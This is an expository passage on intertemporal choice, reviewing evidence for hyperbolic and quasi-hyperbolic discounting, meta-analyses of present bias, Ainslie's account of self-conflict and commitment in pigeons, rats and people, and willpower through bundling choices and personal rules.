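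Experiments with work instead of money provide better evidence of reversals over time. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked participants to divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, participants put off more work than they had planned. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) compared how workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks when they chose two days ahead and when the work was imminent. He found far more present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, when the consequence of the imminent choice was certain than when it was risky.

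### Do people use a discount curve at all?

Some critics accept that people violate exponential discounting but deny that a hyperbolic curve describes their choices. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, proposed that discounting is subadditive, meaning that people discount more over a period when it is divided into parts than when they consider it as a whole.

For example, suppose someone multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9 for a one-month wait, whenever the month starts, and by 0.6 for a one-year wait considered as a whole. This person is exactly as impatient about the twelfth month as about the first. But an experimenter who measures both delays from today finds a factor of 0.9 per month over the short delay and about 0.96 per month over the long one. The person therefore seems to become more patient as the delay grows, which is the usual evidence for hyperbolic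 discounting. If the experimenter asked about the twelve months one by one, the factors would multiply to 0.28 instead of 0.6.

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the length of the interval fixed and change only when it starts. Read's three choice experiments on this question all showed strong subadditive discounting, and none showed that people became more patient as the delay increased. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, then used matching, where people name the amount that would make two options equally good. They again found strong subadditivity, with weak evidence that patience also increases with delay.

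Subadditivity is a problem for every discount curve, including the exponential one. A curve gives each delay a single weight, so the factor for a year must equal the product of the factors for its twelve months. No curve fits someone whose factor for the year is 0.6 but whose monthly factors multiply to 0.28, and their choices depend on how the experimenter divides up the time. But subadditivity doesn't explain Kirby and Herrnstein's result. The person in the example has the same preference between two rewards a month apart however far away they are, so their preference never reverses as the delay changes.

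Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, argued that people often compare options feature by feature instead of computing a value for each. In his account, a person chooses an option that is both larger and sooner if there is one. Otherwise, if only the dates are similar, they choose the larger amount, and if only the amounts are similar, they choose the earlier date. If neither rule applies, they use some other criterion.

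He tested this on 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton in the autumn of 2002, with payments two or three years away. One group chose between $467.00 on June 17, 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 per cent preferred to wait. Another group chose between $467.00 on June 16, 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and only 46 per cent preferred to wait.

Hyperbolic discounters mind a day's delay more the sooner it comes, so one who refuses to wait a day for an extra 39 cents in June 2005 must want more than 39 cents for each earlier day. Over the 365 days from June 2004 to June 2005 that adds up to more than $142, but the larger payment is only $140.07 more. Anyone who refuses the 39 cents should therefore also refuse to wait the year, and the same rule applies to exponential discounters. Yet 54 per cent of the students refused the 39 cents and only 45 per cent refused to wait the year, so at least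 about 9 per cent must have broken the rule. Rubinstein's explanation is that $467.00 and $467.39 look the same to people, so they choose the earlier date.

In a second experiment, Princeton students chose between four payments of $1,000 and four payments of $997 that each came a month sooner. Two weeks later, they chose between the last payment of each series, $1,000 on December 1 and $997 on November 1. Someone with a hyperbolic curve who gives up $3 to get the last payment a month sooner should do the same for the others, which are nearer. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the single early payment but turned down the early series, and 6 did the opposite. In a third experiment, about a quarter of those who answered both questions refused $2 to wait an extra day for a stereo system due in two months, but accepted $120 to wait an extra 60 days for one due the next day.

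The students' answers did not affect what they earned, since Rubinstein gave prizes to a few of them at random, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about real money. His first experiment also compares two different groups of people, and its majorities are small. Still, the hyperbolic curve fails here on the same kind of evidence that researchers had used against the exponential one. Rubinstein's procedure also explains ordinary reversals across delays. Today and a year from now are very different dates, while ten and eleven years from now are similar, so people choose the larger of two distant payments.

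It is therefore safer to treat the hyperbola as a summary of average choices in certain tasks than as a formula that people apply in their heads. An agent that compares dates by similarity can also reverse its preference as time passes, but not always in the same choices as a hyperbolic agent.

### Money and other rewards

According to *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), economists widely accepted in the early 2000s that people are present-biased, but several carefully controlled experiments later found no present bias for money. Economists usually measure present bias with the quasi-hyperbolic β, which is 1 if there is no bias and lower the stronger the bias is.

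The most influential of these was by Andreoni and Sprenger (2012). They wanted to remove two reasons other than discounting for taking money early: people may doubt that the later payment will arrive, and it may be more trouble to collect. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* that Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive, and split the participation fee between the two payment dates so that participants would be paid on both dates whatever they chose.

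Andreoni and Sprenger also introduced the convex time budget. Each participant divides a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, rather than choosing one of two payments, and earns interest on whatever they leave for later. The experimenter varies the interest rate and the dates. Participants are present-biased if, at the same interest rate, they take more money early when the early date is today than when it is some weeks away.

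This method also allows for an extra dollar bringing less pleasure the more money someone has. Suppose a person is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year. If pleasure is proportional to money, a reward a year away has a weight of 0.5. If pleasure grows with the square root of money, the weight is 0.71, and the person is much more patient than they seemed. With a range of interest rates, the experimenter can estimate both the weight and how quickly the pleasure from each extra dollar shrinks.

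Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used this method for both money and work, and found present bias only for work. One likely reason is that people can spend money before or after they receive it. A student with savings can buy dinner tonight whether a payment comes today or next month, so her choice between two payments is weak evidence of when she wants to enjoy things. She can't shift the effort of a boring task in this way, because she has to make the effort on the day she does the work.

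Researchers have since pooled estimates of β from many studies in meta-analyses. They have to allow for selective reporting, because researchers or journals may leave out results that show no present bias or the opposite bias. Small, imprecise studies produce more scattered estimates, so if only those in the expected direction get published, imprecise studies will show more present bias on average than precise ones. One common correction fits a line relating the estimates to their imprecision and uses it to predict the estimate that a perfectly precise study would give.

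Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies that used various methods, updating their 2021 work. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, is the largest of the three, with 1,050 estimates from 130 studies.

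| Meta-analysis | Reward | β before correction | β after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88–0.91 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Cheung and colleagues (2025) | Money | – | 0.94 |
| Cheung and colleagues (2025) | Other than money | 0.75 | No evidence of selective reporting |
| *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | All kinds | 0.92 | 0.95–0.99 |

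The ranges for Imai and colleagues come from different statistical methods. Their estimates for effort rest on only nine studies. The line-fitting correction gives 0.99, which is almost no present bias, while the other two corrections give 0.90 and 0.93, which Imai and colleagues treat as the more plausible range. The thesis also finds signs of selective reporting in studies of real effort, whereas Cheung and colleagues find none for non-monetary rewards as a whole. The size of present bias for effort is therefore less certain than the 0.75 for all non-monetary rewards suggests. Cheung and colleagues say that present bias is weaker for effort than for rewards that people consume.

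For money, the method may explain part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.99. In their 2021 data, Cheung and colleagues found that convex time budgets gave estimates closer to 1 than lists of choices between two payments did, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for other study characteristics. They also found less present bias in university students than in the general adult population. Students at top universities, who take part in many of these experiments, may be a poor group in which to look for self-control problems.

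The estimates imply very different behaviour. In the previous section's choice between 10 units and 16 units three days later, the quasi-hyperbolic agent abandons its plan to wait if β is 0.75 but keeps it if β is 0.94. More generally, an agent abandons a plan to wait only if the later reward seemed better by less than a certain margin when both rewards were still in the future. That margin is about 7 per cent for a β of 0.94 and 33 per cent for a β of 0.75.

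The evidence for steep discounting is strongest at very short delays. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons passed up twice as much food to avoid a wait of 4 seconds, although some of this preference may come from misjudging the time after the meal. In people, Imai and colleagues found more present bias for money when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they received it later the same day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick (2018) in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

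The evidence for reversals also depends heavily on the kind of reward, and it is weakest for money. People are impatient about money. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, estimate an average discount rate of 33 per cent a year after correcting for publication bias, so that $100 due in a year is worth about $75 today. But an exponential discounter can be just as impatient and still stick to a plan. Going back on a plan would take an extra penalty on delayed rewards, which Cheung and colleagues estimate at only about 6 per cent and Imai and colleagues at close to zero.

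## When does a change of preference count as a conflict within the agent?

A person who chooses chocolate ice cream on Monday and vanilla on Tuesday has changed her preference, but nobody would say she is in conflict with herself. A person who resolves at breakfast to stick to a diet and then orders ice cream after dinner does seem conflicted. A change of preference alone therefore doesn't show conflict. Ainslie proposed a test that distinguishes the two cases, even for an agent that values only one kind of reward.

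### Ainslie's argument

Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, reviewed economists' and psychoanalysts' explanations of impulsive behaviour. Some economists blamed a "defect of will" or an inability to picture distant goals. Freud thought that people learn to restrain a pleasure principle with a reality principle, giving up a momentary pleasure for a more certain one later. Ainslie objected that the later psychoanalysts gave no rule relating the force of an impulse to the processes that restrain it. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, traces the same complaint back to Plato. Saying that reason sometimes beats appetite and appetite sometimes beats reason doesn't explain why either of them wins.

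Ainslie's own argument, which he developed over the following thirty years, has five steps:

1. All of a person's options compete on one scale, which he calls reward.
2. People and animals discount reward hyperbolically.
3. A smaller reward can therefore become the preferred one for a while as it comes close, although the person preferred the larger one earlier and will do so again afterwards.
4. Each reward strengthens the behaviour that obtains it, so over many occasions the two rewards train two sets of behaviour. Ainslie calls such a set an interest.
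5. One way to obtain a reward is to stop oneself from choosing its rival later. An interest that is dominant now can therefore gain by forestalling one that would be dominant later.

In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) concludes that a person can be in conflict with herself without having two kinds of motive, or anything in her that governs them. He contrasts this with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego evaluates future choices consistently and discounts them exponentially.

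An interest in this sense is whatever a person has learned to do for a certain reward, not a little person inside her. Scott-Kakures explains that for Ainslie a compulsion such as miserliness can be dominant for years and an addictive preference for hours or days. With an itch or a pain, the preference passes so quickly that the person hardly notices having taken part.

The first step is close to a definition. Ainslie counts anything that makes the preceding behaviour more likely as a reward, so no observed choice could show that people fail to choose what rewards them most. The second step is an empirical claim, with strong evidence for food at short delays and weak evidence for money. The last two steps apply to any creature whose rankings reverse predictably, even if its discounting isn't hyperbolic.

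### The forestalling test

Ainslie would not say the ice cream eater has separate interests in chocolate and vanilla, because while she prefers chocolate she gains nothing by blocking a later switch to vanilla. Suppose chocolate brings her 10 units of reward on Monday and vanilla 8, but on Tuesday, when she is tired of chocolate, vanilla brings 10 and chocolate 8. On Monday she already prefers vanilla for Tuesday, so removing that option would reduce her reward by 2 units.

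Her diet and her taste for ice cream do form separate interests. By her preferences at breakfast, she would be better off with no ice cream in the house that evening. By her preferences in the evening, she would be better off if she had not promised her family to lose weight. Each interest is served by making the other less likely to prevail.

The size of the conflict can be measured by how much reward the agent would give up to change which options it has. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 values 10 units on day 10 at 2.86 and 16 units on day 13 at 3.76. If it knows that it will take the 10 on day 10, it can expect only the 2.86, so it would give up as much as 0.9 units on day 0 to have the 10 removed as an option. On day 10 it would give up as much as 0.86 units to get that option back. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 or 0.8 would give up nothing on either day, because its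 later choice will match its current preference.

The test also gives the right result for news, such as the payer's bankruptcy in the first section. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of that news. Ignoring discounting, an agent that plans to wait for $110 can expect $109 on average if it can still switch to $100, and $99 if it has bound itself to wait. The agent can foresee that it might change its mind, but it would be worse off if it prevented the change.

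A reversal over time is therefore a conflict when the agent can foresee it and, judged by its earlier preferences, gains by preventing it. This criterion doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. The agent whose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.8 on day 10 discounts exponentially throughout. But if it knows about the drop and still weighs the future at 0.9 until then, it would give up as much as 0.58 units of reward on day 0 to stop itself from taking the reward of 10.

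An agent needs only a modest ability to foresee its later choices. It may work them out by reasoning, or it may have learned how a situation ends by being in it many times. Without this ability, its earlier preference never affects the outcome. Designers of artificial agents also have to deal with this difference between agents that predict their own later choices and agents that don't.

### Animals that bind themselves

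If the criterion describes something real, some creatures should give up options in advance to keep themselves from taking them. Animals provide the cleanest evidence, since they have no ideals of self-control and don't try to please the experimenter.

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait. The pigeons always took the small, immediate meal. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two options, each followed by a delay of T seconds. One option led to the same choice between the two meals, and the other led only to the large, delayed meal. When T was short, the pigeons picked the option that kept both meals available and then took the small one, but when T was long, they picked the option with only the large meal.

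The second option's only advantage is that it removes the small meal, since a pigeon that kept both meals available could still wait for the large one. If a pigeon discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per second, the small meal is worth 2/(1 + T) at the first choice and the large one 4/(5 + T), so the pigeon should start to bind itself by choosing the second option once T exceeds 3 seconds. If it discounted exponentially, its ranking of the two meals would not depend on T.

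This experiment comes closer to showing a reversal over time than those in which animals only chose between near and distant pairs of meals, because the pigeons made an early choice and a late choice about the same meals, and the two choices disagreed. The pigeons also learned to predict their own behaviour, in the only sense that the criterion requires. They may have learned only that one option ends with a small meal and the other with a large one, but the first option ends with a small meal only because of what the pigeon does later.

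*Commitment Passage*, an excerpt from Ainslie's book *Picoeconomics* (1992), describes an experiment he published in 1974. Ten pigeons received a small meal immediately if they pecked a key, and a larger one a few seconds later if they did not. Most of them pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Several seconds before this choice, they could also peck a key of a different colour, and doing so made the small meal unavailable on that trial. Three of the ten came to peck this earlier key consistently.

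He then changed the effect or timing of the early peck. The three birds did not peck early when doing so had no effect, so they hadn't simply been drawn to a lit key. They did not peck early when the small meal became available only if they did, so they hadn't been pecking to get the small meal. They also did not peck early when they could do so only very shortly before the choice. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this last result, because by then the small meal already looks better and the bird has no reason to give it up.

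Seven of the ten birds never learned to bind themselves. They may not have understood what the early key did, or their early preference for the larger meal may have been too weak. Ainslie mentions that pigeons learned more readily when Hayes and colleagues (1981) put the early response on a separate key, which suggests that the first explanation applies to at least some of the birds. Some of the pecks behind the 95 per cent figure may also have been closer to a reflex than to a preference for the small meal, since Williams and Williams found in 1969 that pigeons go on pecking a lit key even when pecking loses them food. This is less of a worry in Rachlin and Green's experiment, where the birds had to choose one meal or the other.

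Rats behave similarly with punishments, where the temptation is to postpone. Deluty and colleagues (1983) let rats press a bar that committed them to a smaller, earlier electric shock instead of a larger, later one. According to Ainslie, the longer the delay before the earlier shock, the more likely the rats were to commit themselves. Suppose the larger shock is twice as bad and comes 4 seconds after the smaller one, and take k = 1 again. When the small shock is due immediately, it has a weight of 1 against 0.4 for the large one, so the rat would put it off and suffer the large one. When the small shock is 10 seconds away, the weights are 0.09 and 0.13, so the rat would choose the small shock.

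In these experiments a commitment could not be reversed, but pigeons will also choose one that only punishes a lapse. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), the birds could choose a path on which they could still take the smaller, sooner meal but were punished if they did. They chose this path, and then occasionally took the small meal anyway. They could have had the same meal without punishment on the other path, so an agent with one stable ranking would have no reason to do this unless it was experimenting or made a mistake.

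### How people get in their own way

People have many more ways to bind themselves than pigeons do. Ainslie quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that small shops survived in poor neighbourhoods despite their high prices because customers did not trust themselves with large stocks. Customers who couldn't keep away from alcohol at home were in effect paying the shopkeeper to store it and serve it to them a little at a time. The extra price measures what a customer gives up to bind herself, although some of Marshall's customers may have lacked the cash to buy in bulk.

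Experimenters can separate binding oneself to wait from only intending to wait. In *Restricting Temptations*, men could view a mildly appealing erotic image immediately or a more appealing one after a delay. In one condition, they could choose to wait but change their minds at any time during the delay. In another, they could remove the immediate image. Rewards, delays and trial lengths were the same in both, so a man who was sure he would stick to his decision would have no reason to prefer removing the immediate image.

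Binding can prevent a choice without changing what the person wants. Ainslie cites a study in which contracts with fines reduced smoking, but only while the contracts were in force. If the contracts had changed how the smokers ranked their options, the effect should have lasted longer.

Forestalling can also serve a short-range interest. Scott-Kakures describes a smoker who tells everyone he knows that he is giving up, so that a relapse would embarrass him, and who then finds himself taking long solitary drives in the country to smoke. Ainslie adds that interests can help each other. A person who wants to stand up to a bully but loses his nerve whenever he gets the chance may get drunk first for courage, though he would not otherwise allow himself to drink. His brief preference for drink defeats a longer-lasting wish to avoid embarrassment and so serves an even longer-lasting wish to be treated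 properly. A simple division into reason and appetite does not allow for a short-range interest helping a long-range one.

People can also look away from a temptation, or cultivate a feeling that displaces it. Ainslie notes that someone who avoids thinking about a subject may miss something he needs to know, and someone who suppresses desire early and often may lose the capacity to enjoy it. People accept these drawbacks to influence their own later choices, which is evidence of conflict, just as paying Marshall's high prices is.

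### Is there a conflict if only one preference rules at a time?

The dieter wanted to lose weight when she made her resolution, and she wants ice cream when she orders it. If she never prefers both at once, a critic can say that she has changed and has nobody to be in conflict with. Time-indexed players in a game, such as those in the model by Gan and colleagues, may just be a convenient way to describe this change. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* similarly argues that a person who puts off a task may be doing so intentionally at the time, even if she regrets it later.

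Opponents don't have to be present at the same time. Two people who share a kitchen but work opposite shifts can be in conflict if one hides the biscuits every morning and the other finds them every night, because each spends effort on defeating the other's choice. The pigeon that removes its own small meal and the smoker who drives into the country also spend effort on defeating a choice they would make at another time.

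An agent whose ranking of options stays the same can ignore any option it doesn't want, so it gains nothing from removing one unless other people would exploit the option or merely considering it takes effort. If neither exception applies and an agent still gives something up to remove an option from its own future, saying that it changed its mind doesn't explain why it did so.

The critic is right about reversals that the agent cannot foresee. Suppose an agent plans to wait but takes the smaller reward instead, and can neither predict this nor learn from it. Its plans fail, and an observer might call it inefficient, but it is not in conflict with itself because no part of its behaviour opposes another.

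### Is this weakness of will?

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is doing one thing while judging that another would be better. The novelist John Cheever wrote in his journals for years that he drank too much and that drink disgusted him, yet he reached for the whiskey bottle each noon. Scott-Kakures points out that hyperbolic discounting accounts for inconsistency between times, whereas many philosophers regard akrasia as inconsistency at a single time. The akratic person believes he ought to leave the bottle alone even as he reaches for it, while an impulsive person just thinks "what the heck". Ainslie's theory of hyperbolic discounting seems to describe the impulsive person, and Scott-Kakures wonders whether it explains akrasia or only represents it in another form.

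Ainslie replies that the belief that another action is better is itself a tactic in the conflict. A person who has resolved not to drink before the evening has a reason to regard this rule as a discovery about what is good for him, because a belief is more stable than a rule he has made up. When he gives in, he still holds the belief, but the rule behind it was too weak to change what he did. Ainslie explains how such rules work in his theory of willpower. Scott-Kakures calls the idea remarkable but wishes Ainslie had said more about it.

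A hyperbolic agent can also disapprove of its present choice in a more limited way, by preferring to choose differently next time. On day 10, the agent with k = 0.25 takes the 10 units. But on that same day, it prefers to wait when considering the same choice ten days later, between 10 units on day 20 and 16 on day 23. Similarly, Cheever at noon could want this drink and also want a life without noon drinking, and the same discount curve would produce both wishes.

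This falls short of what the philosophers describe, because when the agent takes the drink, it doesn't judge that to be the worse choice. Its only scale for comparing choices is the one on which the drink has just ranked highest. If real weakness of will requires such a judgment, an agent with a single reward can be in conflict with itself but cannot be weak-willed.

### One valuation or two systems?

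Many economists and neuroscientists instead place the conflict between separate sources of motivation. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews this tradition to argue against it. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) described a farsighted planner who has to rely on a shortsighted doer. Loewenstein (1996) proposed that visceral states such as hunger, craving or fear drive the doer. McClure and colleagues (2004) connected this idea to quasi-hyperbolic discounting and its penalty on delayed rewards. They scanned people's brains during choices about money and reported that some areas, which humans share with other animals, responded only to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at any delay.

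The visceral account explains some things that a discount curve based on delay alone does not. Ainslie himself describes experiments in which Mischel and colleagues offered children a less preferred food immediately or a preferred one if they waited fifteen minutes. The children usually waited if the food was out of sight, and could wait longer if they had toys or something else to think about. The delay was the same in every case, so something other than delay affected their choices. The account would also explain why researchers find more present bias for things that people consume than for money.

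Kable and Glimcher (2007) challenged the evidence from brain scans. Their participants chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. Only the delayed option changed from trial to trial. Activity in several of the areas that McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards rose and fell with the value that each person placed on the delayed sum, as inferred from that person's choices. This suggests that a single valuation covers all delays. A single valuation also explains the earlier result, because if people value immediate rewards more, an area that tracks value will be more active when one is on offer.

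Later work is mixed. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* reports that activity in the insula, a region of the cortex, very early in a decision predicted what people would choose. It concludes that choices in the presence of immediate rewards are largely reflexive. This early signal is compatible with a separate impulsive system, but also with a single valuation that quickly gives immediate rewards a high value.

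Ainslie has two further objections. First, if someone's appetite can be aroused at any time, and the penalty on delayed rewards disappears whenever it is, then it is unclear when the delay starts, and the theory no longer makes definite predictions about when people will give in. Second, he thinks the patient system needs explaining. Infants are impatient, adults are impatient for relief from boredom or noise, and financial prudence is an extreme within a wide range of discount rates. Ainslie infers that people learn to be patient, and he argues that people with steep exponential discount curves would never have a reason to learn it, because they would never want anything other than what they will choose.

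Visceral arousal doesn't create a conflict by itself. Hunger makes food more rewarding, and an agent that expects to be hungry at noon can include this in its plans. If it discounts exponentially, it will plan in the morning to eat what it will want at noon, so its change of preference is not a conflict. A conflict arises only if the calm agent foresees the satisfaction and still values it less than the aroused agent does. An agent that merely underestimated its hunger has made a forecasting mistake, which experience could correct.

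Two systems can, however, produce a conflict that neither would have alone. McClure and colleagues (2007) replaced the sudden penalty with a weighted sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow. Suppose the steep system has a discount factor of 0.5 per day, the shallow one 0.95, and each contributes half of the total. Given a choice between 10 units on day 10 and 16 on day 13, the steep system would always take the 10 and the shallow one would always wait. Together they value the two rewards at 3.00 and 4.11 on day 0, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10 the values are 10 and 7.86, and the agent takes the 10. A single non-exponential curve could also describe these choices, so an observer could not tell from them how many systems were involved. On day 0 this agent would give up as much as 1.1 units to have the 10 removed, while an agent with only one of the two systems would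 give up nothing.

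## How can an agent control itself if nothing in it governs?

A pigeon that removes its small meal, or a dieter who keeps no ice cream in the house, deals with a temptation by putting it out of reach. But people also turn down a drink that is right in front of them, and they usually credit this to willpower. If an agent has only competing rewards and no faculty to govern them, it is hard to see where willpower could come from, because when the drink is close, it is the most valuable option on the only scale the agent has.

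Ainslie answers that the agent can change what it compares. Instead of weighing one drink against one sober evening, it can weigh drinking on all such evenings against abstaining on all of them. This bundling, as he calls it, can make waiting the better option without any new source of motivation.

### Adding up a series

Suppose the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 faces the same choice every ten days, between 10 units at once and 16 units three days later. The next table shows the value on day 0 of always taking the 10 units and of always waiting for the 16, for series of different lengths.

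| Choices in the series | Always take the 10 | Always wait for the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.14 |
| 2 | 12.86 | 12.91 |
| 3 | 14.52 | 15.28 |
| 10 | 19.42 | 22.67 |

If the agent makes each choice separately, it takes the sooner reward. If it makes two choices together, it slightly prefers the later rewards, and with three the preference is clear. Its discount curve is the same throughout. In today's choice, the later reward is worth 0.86 units less to the agent than the sooner one. But the rewards in the next choice are 10 and 13 days away, and at that distance the later reward of 16 is worth 0.91 units more than the sooner one. The choice after that adds another 0.70 units in favour of waiting.

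An exponential agent chooses the same way whether it takes choices one at a time or adds up a series of them. With γ = 0.8, today's rewards are worth 10 and 8.19, and every ten days of delay multiplies both values by 0.107. Over three choices ten days apart, the totals are 11.19 and 9.17, so the first option is still worth 22 per cent more, as it is in a single choice. This holds for a series of any length, because both totals contain the same factor (1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + …). An agent with γ = 0.9 waits in either case.

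Bundling works for some quasi-hyperbolic agents but not others. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, waiting today is worth 1.84 units less than taking the 10, and all the later choices together add at most 0.62 in favour of waiting, however long the series is. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, two choices are enough, since waiting twice is worth 17.74 and taking the 10 twice is worth 15.43. Bundling therefore works only if the agent is already patient about everything that isn't immediate. Ainslie objects that this assumes what a theory of self-control should explain, because he thinks people start life with steep discount curves and have to learn patience.

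He illustrates the difference with a reward of 10 whose value falls to 1 at a delay of ten time units on both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. Ten such rewards, arriving ten units apart, are together worth 1.11 to the exponential agent and 3.08 to the hyperbolic one. Distant rewards keep enough value on a hyperbolic curve that many of them together can outweigh a nearby temptation.

### Just this once

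The table leaves out the plan the agent likes best. Over three choices, the agent could also give in today and wait the next two times, or wait today and give in the next two times.

| Today | The next two choices | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 | Wait | 16.13 |
| Wait | Wait | 15.28 |
| Take the 10 | Take the 10 | 14.52 |
| Wait | Take the 10 | 13.67 |

The best plan is to give in just this once. But ten days later the agent will rank its options in the same way and give in again. If an outsider forced it to make a single choice for the whole series, it couldn't plan to give in only once, and it would wait. Without an outsider, it needs some reason to think it can't have the 16.13.

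Ainslie proposes that the agent doesn't know for certain what it will do next time, and that its best evidence is what it does now. If it gives in today, it must expect to give in again, and if it waits today, it can expect to go on waiting. The choice is then between the two middle rows of the table, and waiting has the higher value, 15.28 to 14.52. Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction, because the agent's forecast of its behaviour helps determine that behaviour.

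The evidence need not be conclusive. Waiting today is worth 0.86 units less than giving in, but waiting on the next two occasions is worth 1.61 units more than giving in on them. So the agent will wait if it thinks giving in today would lower its chance of waiting on each of those occasions by more than 53 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, a drop of more than 21 points is enough.

Monterosso and Ainslie (1999) made the same point with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her she will never smoke again after today, smoking this one seems harmless. In both cases today's choice has no bearing on later ones, so she is comparing only one cigarette with one abstention. They conclude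 that today's choice matters to her as a precedent.

The second table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here waiting is cooperation, taking the 10 is defection, and the players are the same agent at successive times. People who play the game repeatedly can keep cooperating if each knows that defecting now will lose them the other's cooperation later.

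However, each successive self moves only once. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2003) describes a game that Ainslie presented to a conference audience to show how cooperation could still arise. He would go along the rows asking each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who defected would get a euro, while anyone who cooperated would earn ten cents each for herself and everyone else in the room. The game would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played.

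A player whose choice doesn't influence the others gains 90 cents by defecting. But if 15 people are still to play and all will follow her example, she gets 1.60 euros by cooperating and one euro by defecting. Cooperating pays whenever more than nine people will follow her. This requires only that each player treat her own move as a sign of what later players will do, not that anyone be generous or take revenge.

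### Rules, exceptions and lapses

A personal rule, such as "no drink before nine in the evening", determines which choices belong to the series. Once an agent has such a rule, whether it gives in depends less on how close the temptation is and more on whether it thinks today counts. Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve would not affect her sobriety during the rest of the year. She might then reason the same way about her birthday, a friend's birthday and Saturdays. An exception does little harm if it is rare and obvious, because the agent will not take it as a precedent for an ordinary day.

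Some rules have a boundary that is easy to see, which Ainslie calls a bright line. Drinkers have one between some drinking and none, but dieters don't, because they have to eat something and more than one diet is reasonable. He reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep their weight down long term. These figures fit his theory, but they don't isolate the effect of bright lines, since hunger and metabolism also make it hard for dieters to keep weight off.

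A lapse can make the rule fail. The agent in the tables waits because it expects to keep waiting. If it has given in often enough to expect to do so again whatever it does now, it has only the rewards in today's choice to compare, and 10 is more than 9.14. Each lapse then makes the next more likely. Monterosso and colleagues (2002) looked for an asymmetry between the effects of defection and cooperation in people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at computer terminals and received false reports of their partner's moves. The harm from a reported defection was larger and lasted longer than the benefit from later reports of cooperation. The psychologist Alexander Bain had written in 1886 that one gain on the wrong side undoes many conquests on the right.

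Ainslie interprets the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups in the same way. They tell members to admit that they are helpless against their addiction. He thinks this admission, though it sounds like giving up, stops members from treating a drink as an exception that risks only a little of their credibility. All of their sobriety then depends on every drink.

Rules also have drawbacks. According to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* argues that choosing by rules makes people rigid and compulsive, encourages them to deceive themselves about lapses, and dulls the appetites that make rewards worth having. A miser may succeed at self-control and be worse off for it. Rules can also make people look like exponential discounters. Ainslie suggests that someone who competes with others over money may adopt exponential discounting as a personal rule, and keep to it as long as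 the rate isn't so low that he is constantly tempted to break it. His underlying discount curve would still be hyperbolic.

### Can an agent bargain with its own past?

When two people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each can punish the other's defection at the next meeting. An agent can't punish its past self, which has already enjoyed the 10 units. Ainslie concedes this, but he argues that a lapse does similar damage by lowering expectations. Someone who breaks her diet today expects less from the diet, so she has less to lose by breaking it again tomorrow. If she does, she frustrates her earlier self, who wanted her to keep to it.

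The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a related objection to Ainslie's earlier book, *Picoeconomics*, and Scott-Kakures thinks it is still pressing. Bratman asks whether abstaining today gives a person a reason to abstain tomorrow. Tomorrow she may recall that she abstained in the same situation the day before, and conclude that she will abstain again. Scott-Kakures points out that this doesn't look like deliberation, because the person is using her own behaviour to predict what she will do when she is supposed to be deciding it.

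The arithmetic partly answers this. On day 10 the agent has a reason to wait if waiting then will keep it likely to wait later, and its record can affect whether it expects this. But the agent can't get that expectation from the arithmetic. An agent that believes its choices are linked waits, and its record then supports that belief, while an agent that sees no link takes the 10 every time and never discovers that it could have done better. Neither has miscalculated, so Bratman can still ask what makes the more hopeful expectation reasonable.

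In his 2012 statement of the theory, Ainslie accepts that nobody can calculate a person's choice from her prior incentives alone, because the choice also depends on how she interprets it. He suspects this is why economists have avoided the idea. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's models, for example, agents that foresee their lapses take them as given and plan around them.

### Other theories of willpower

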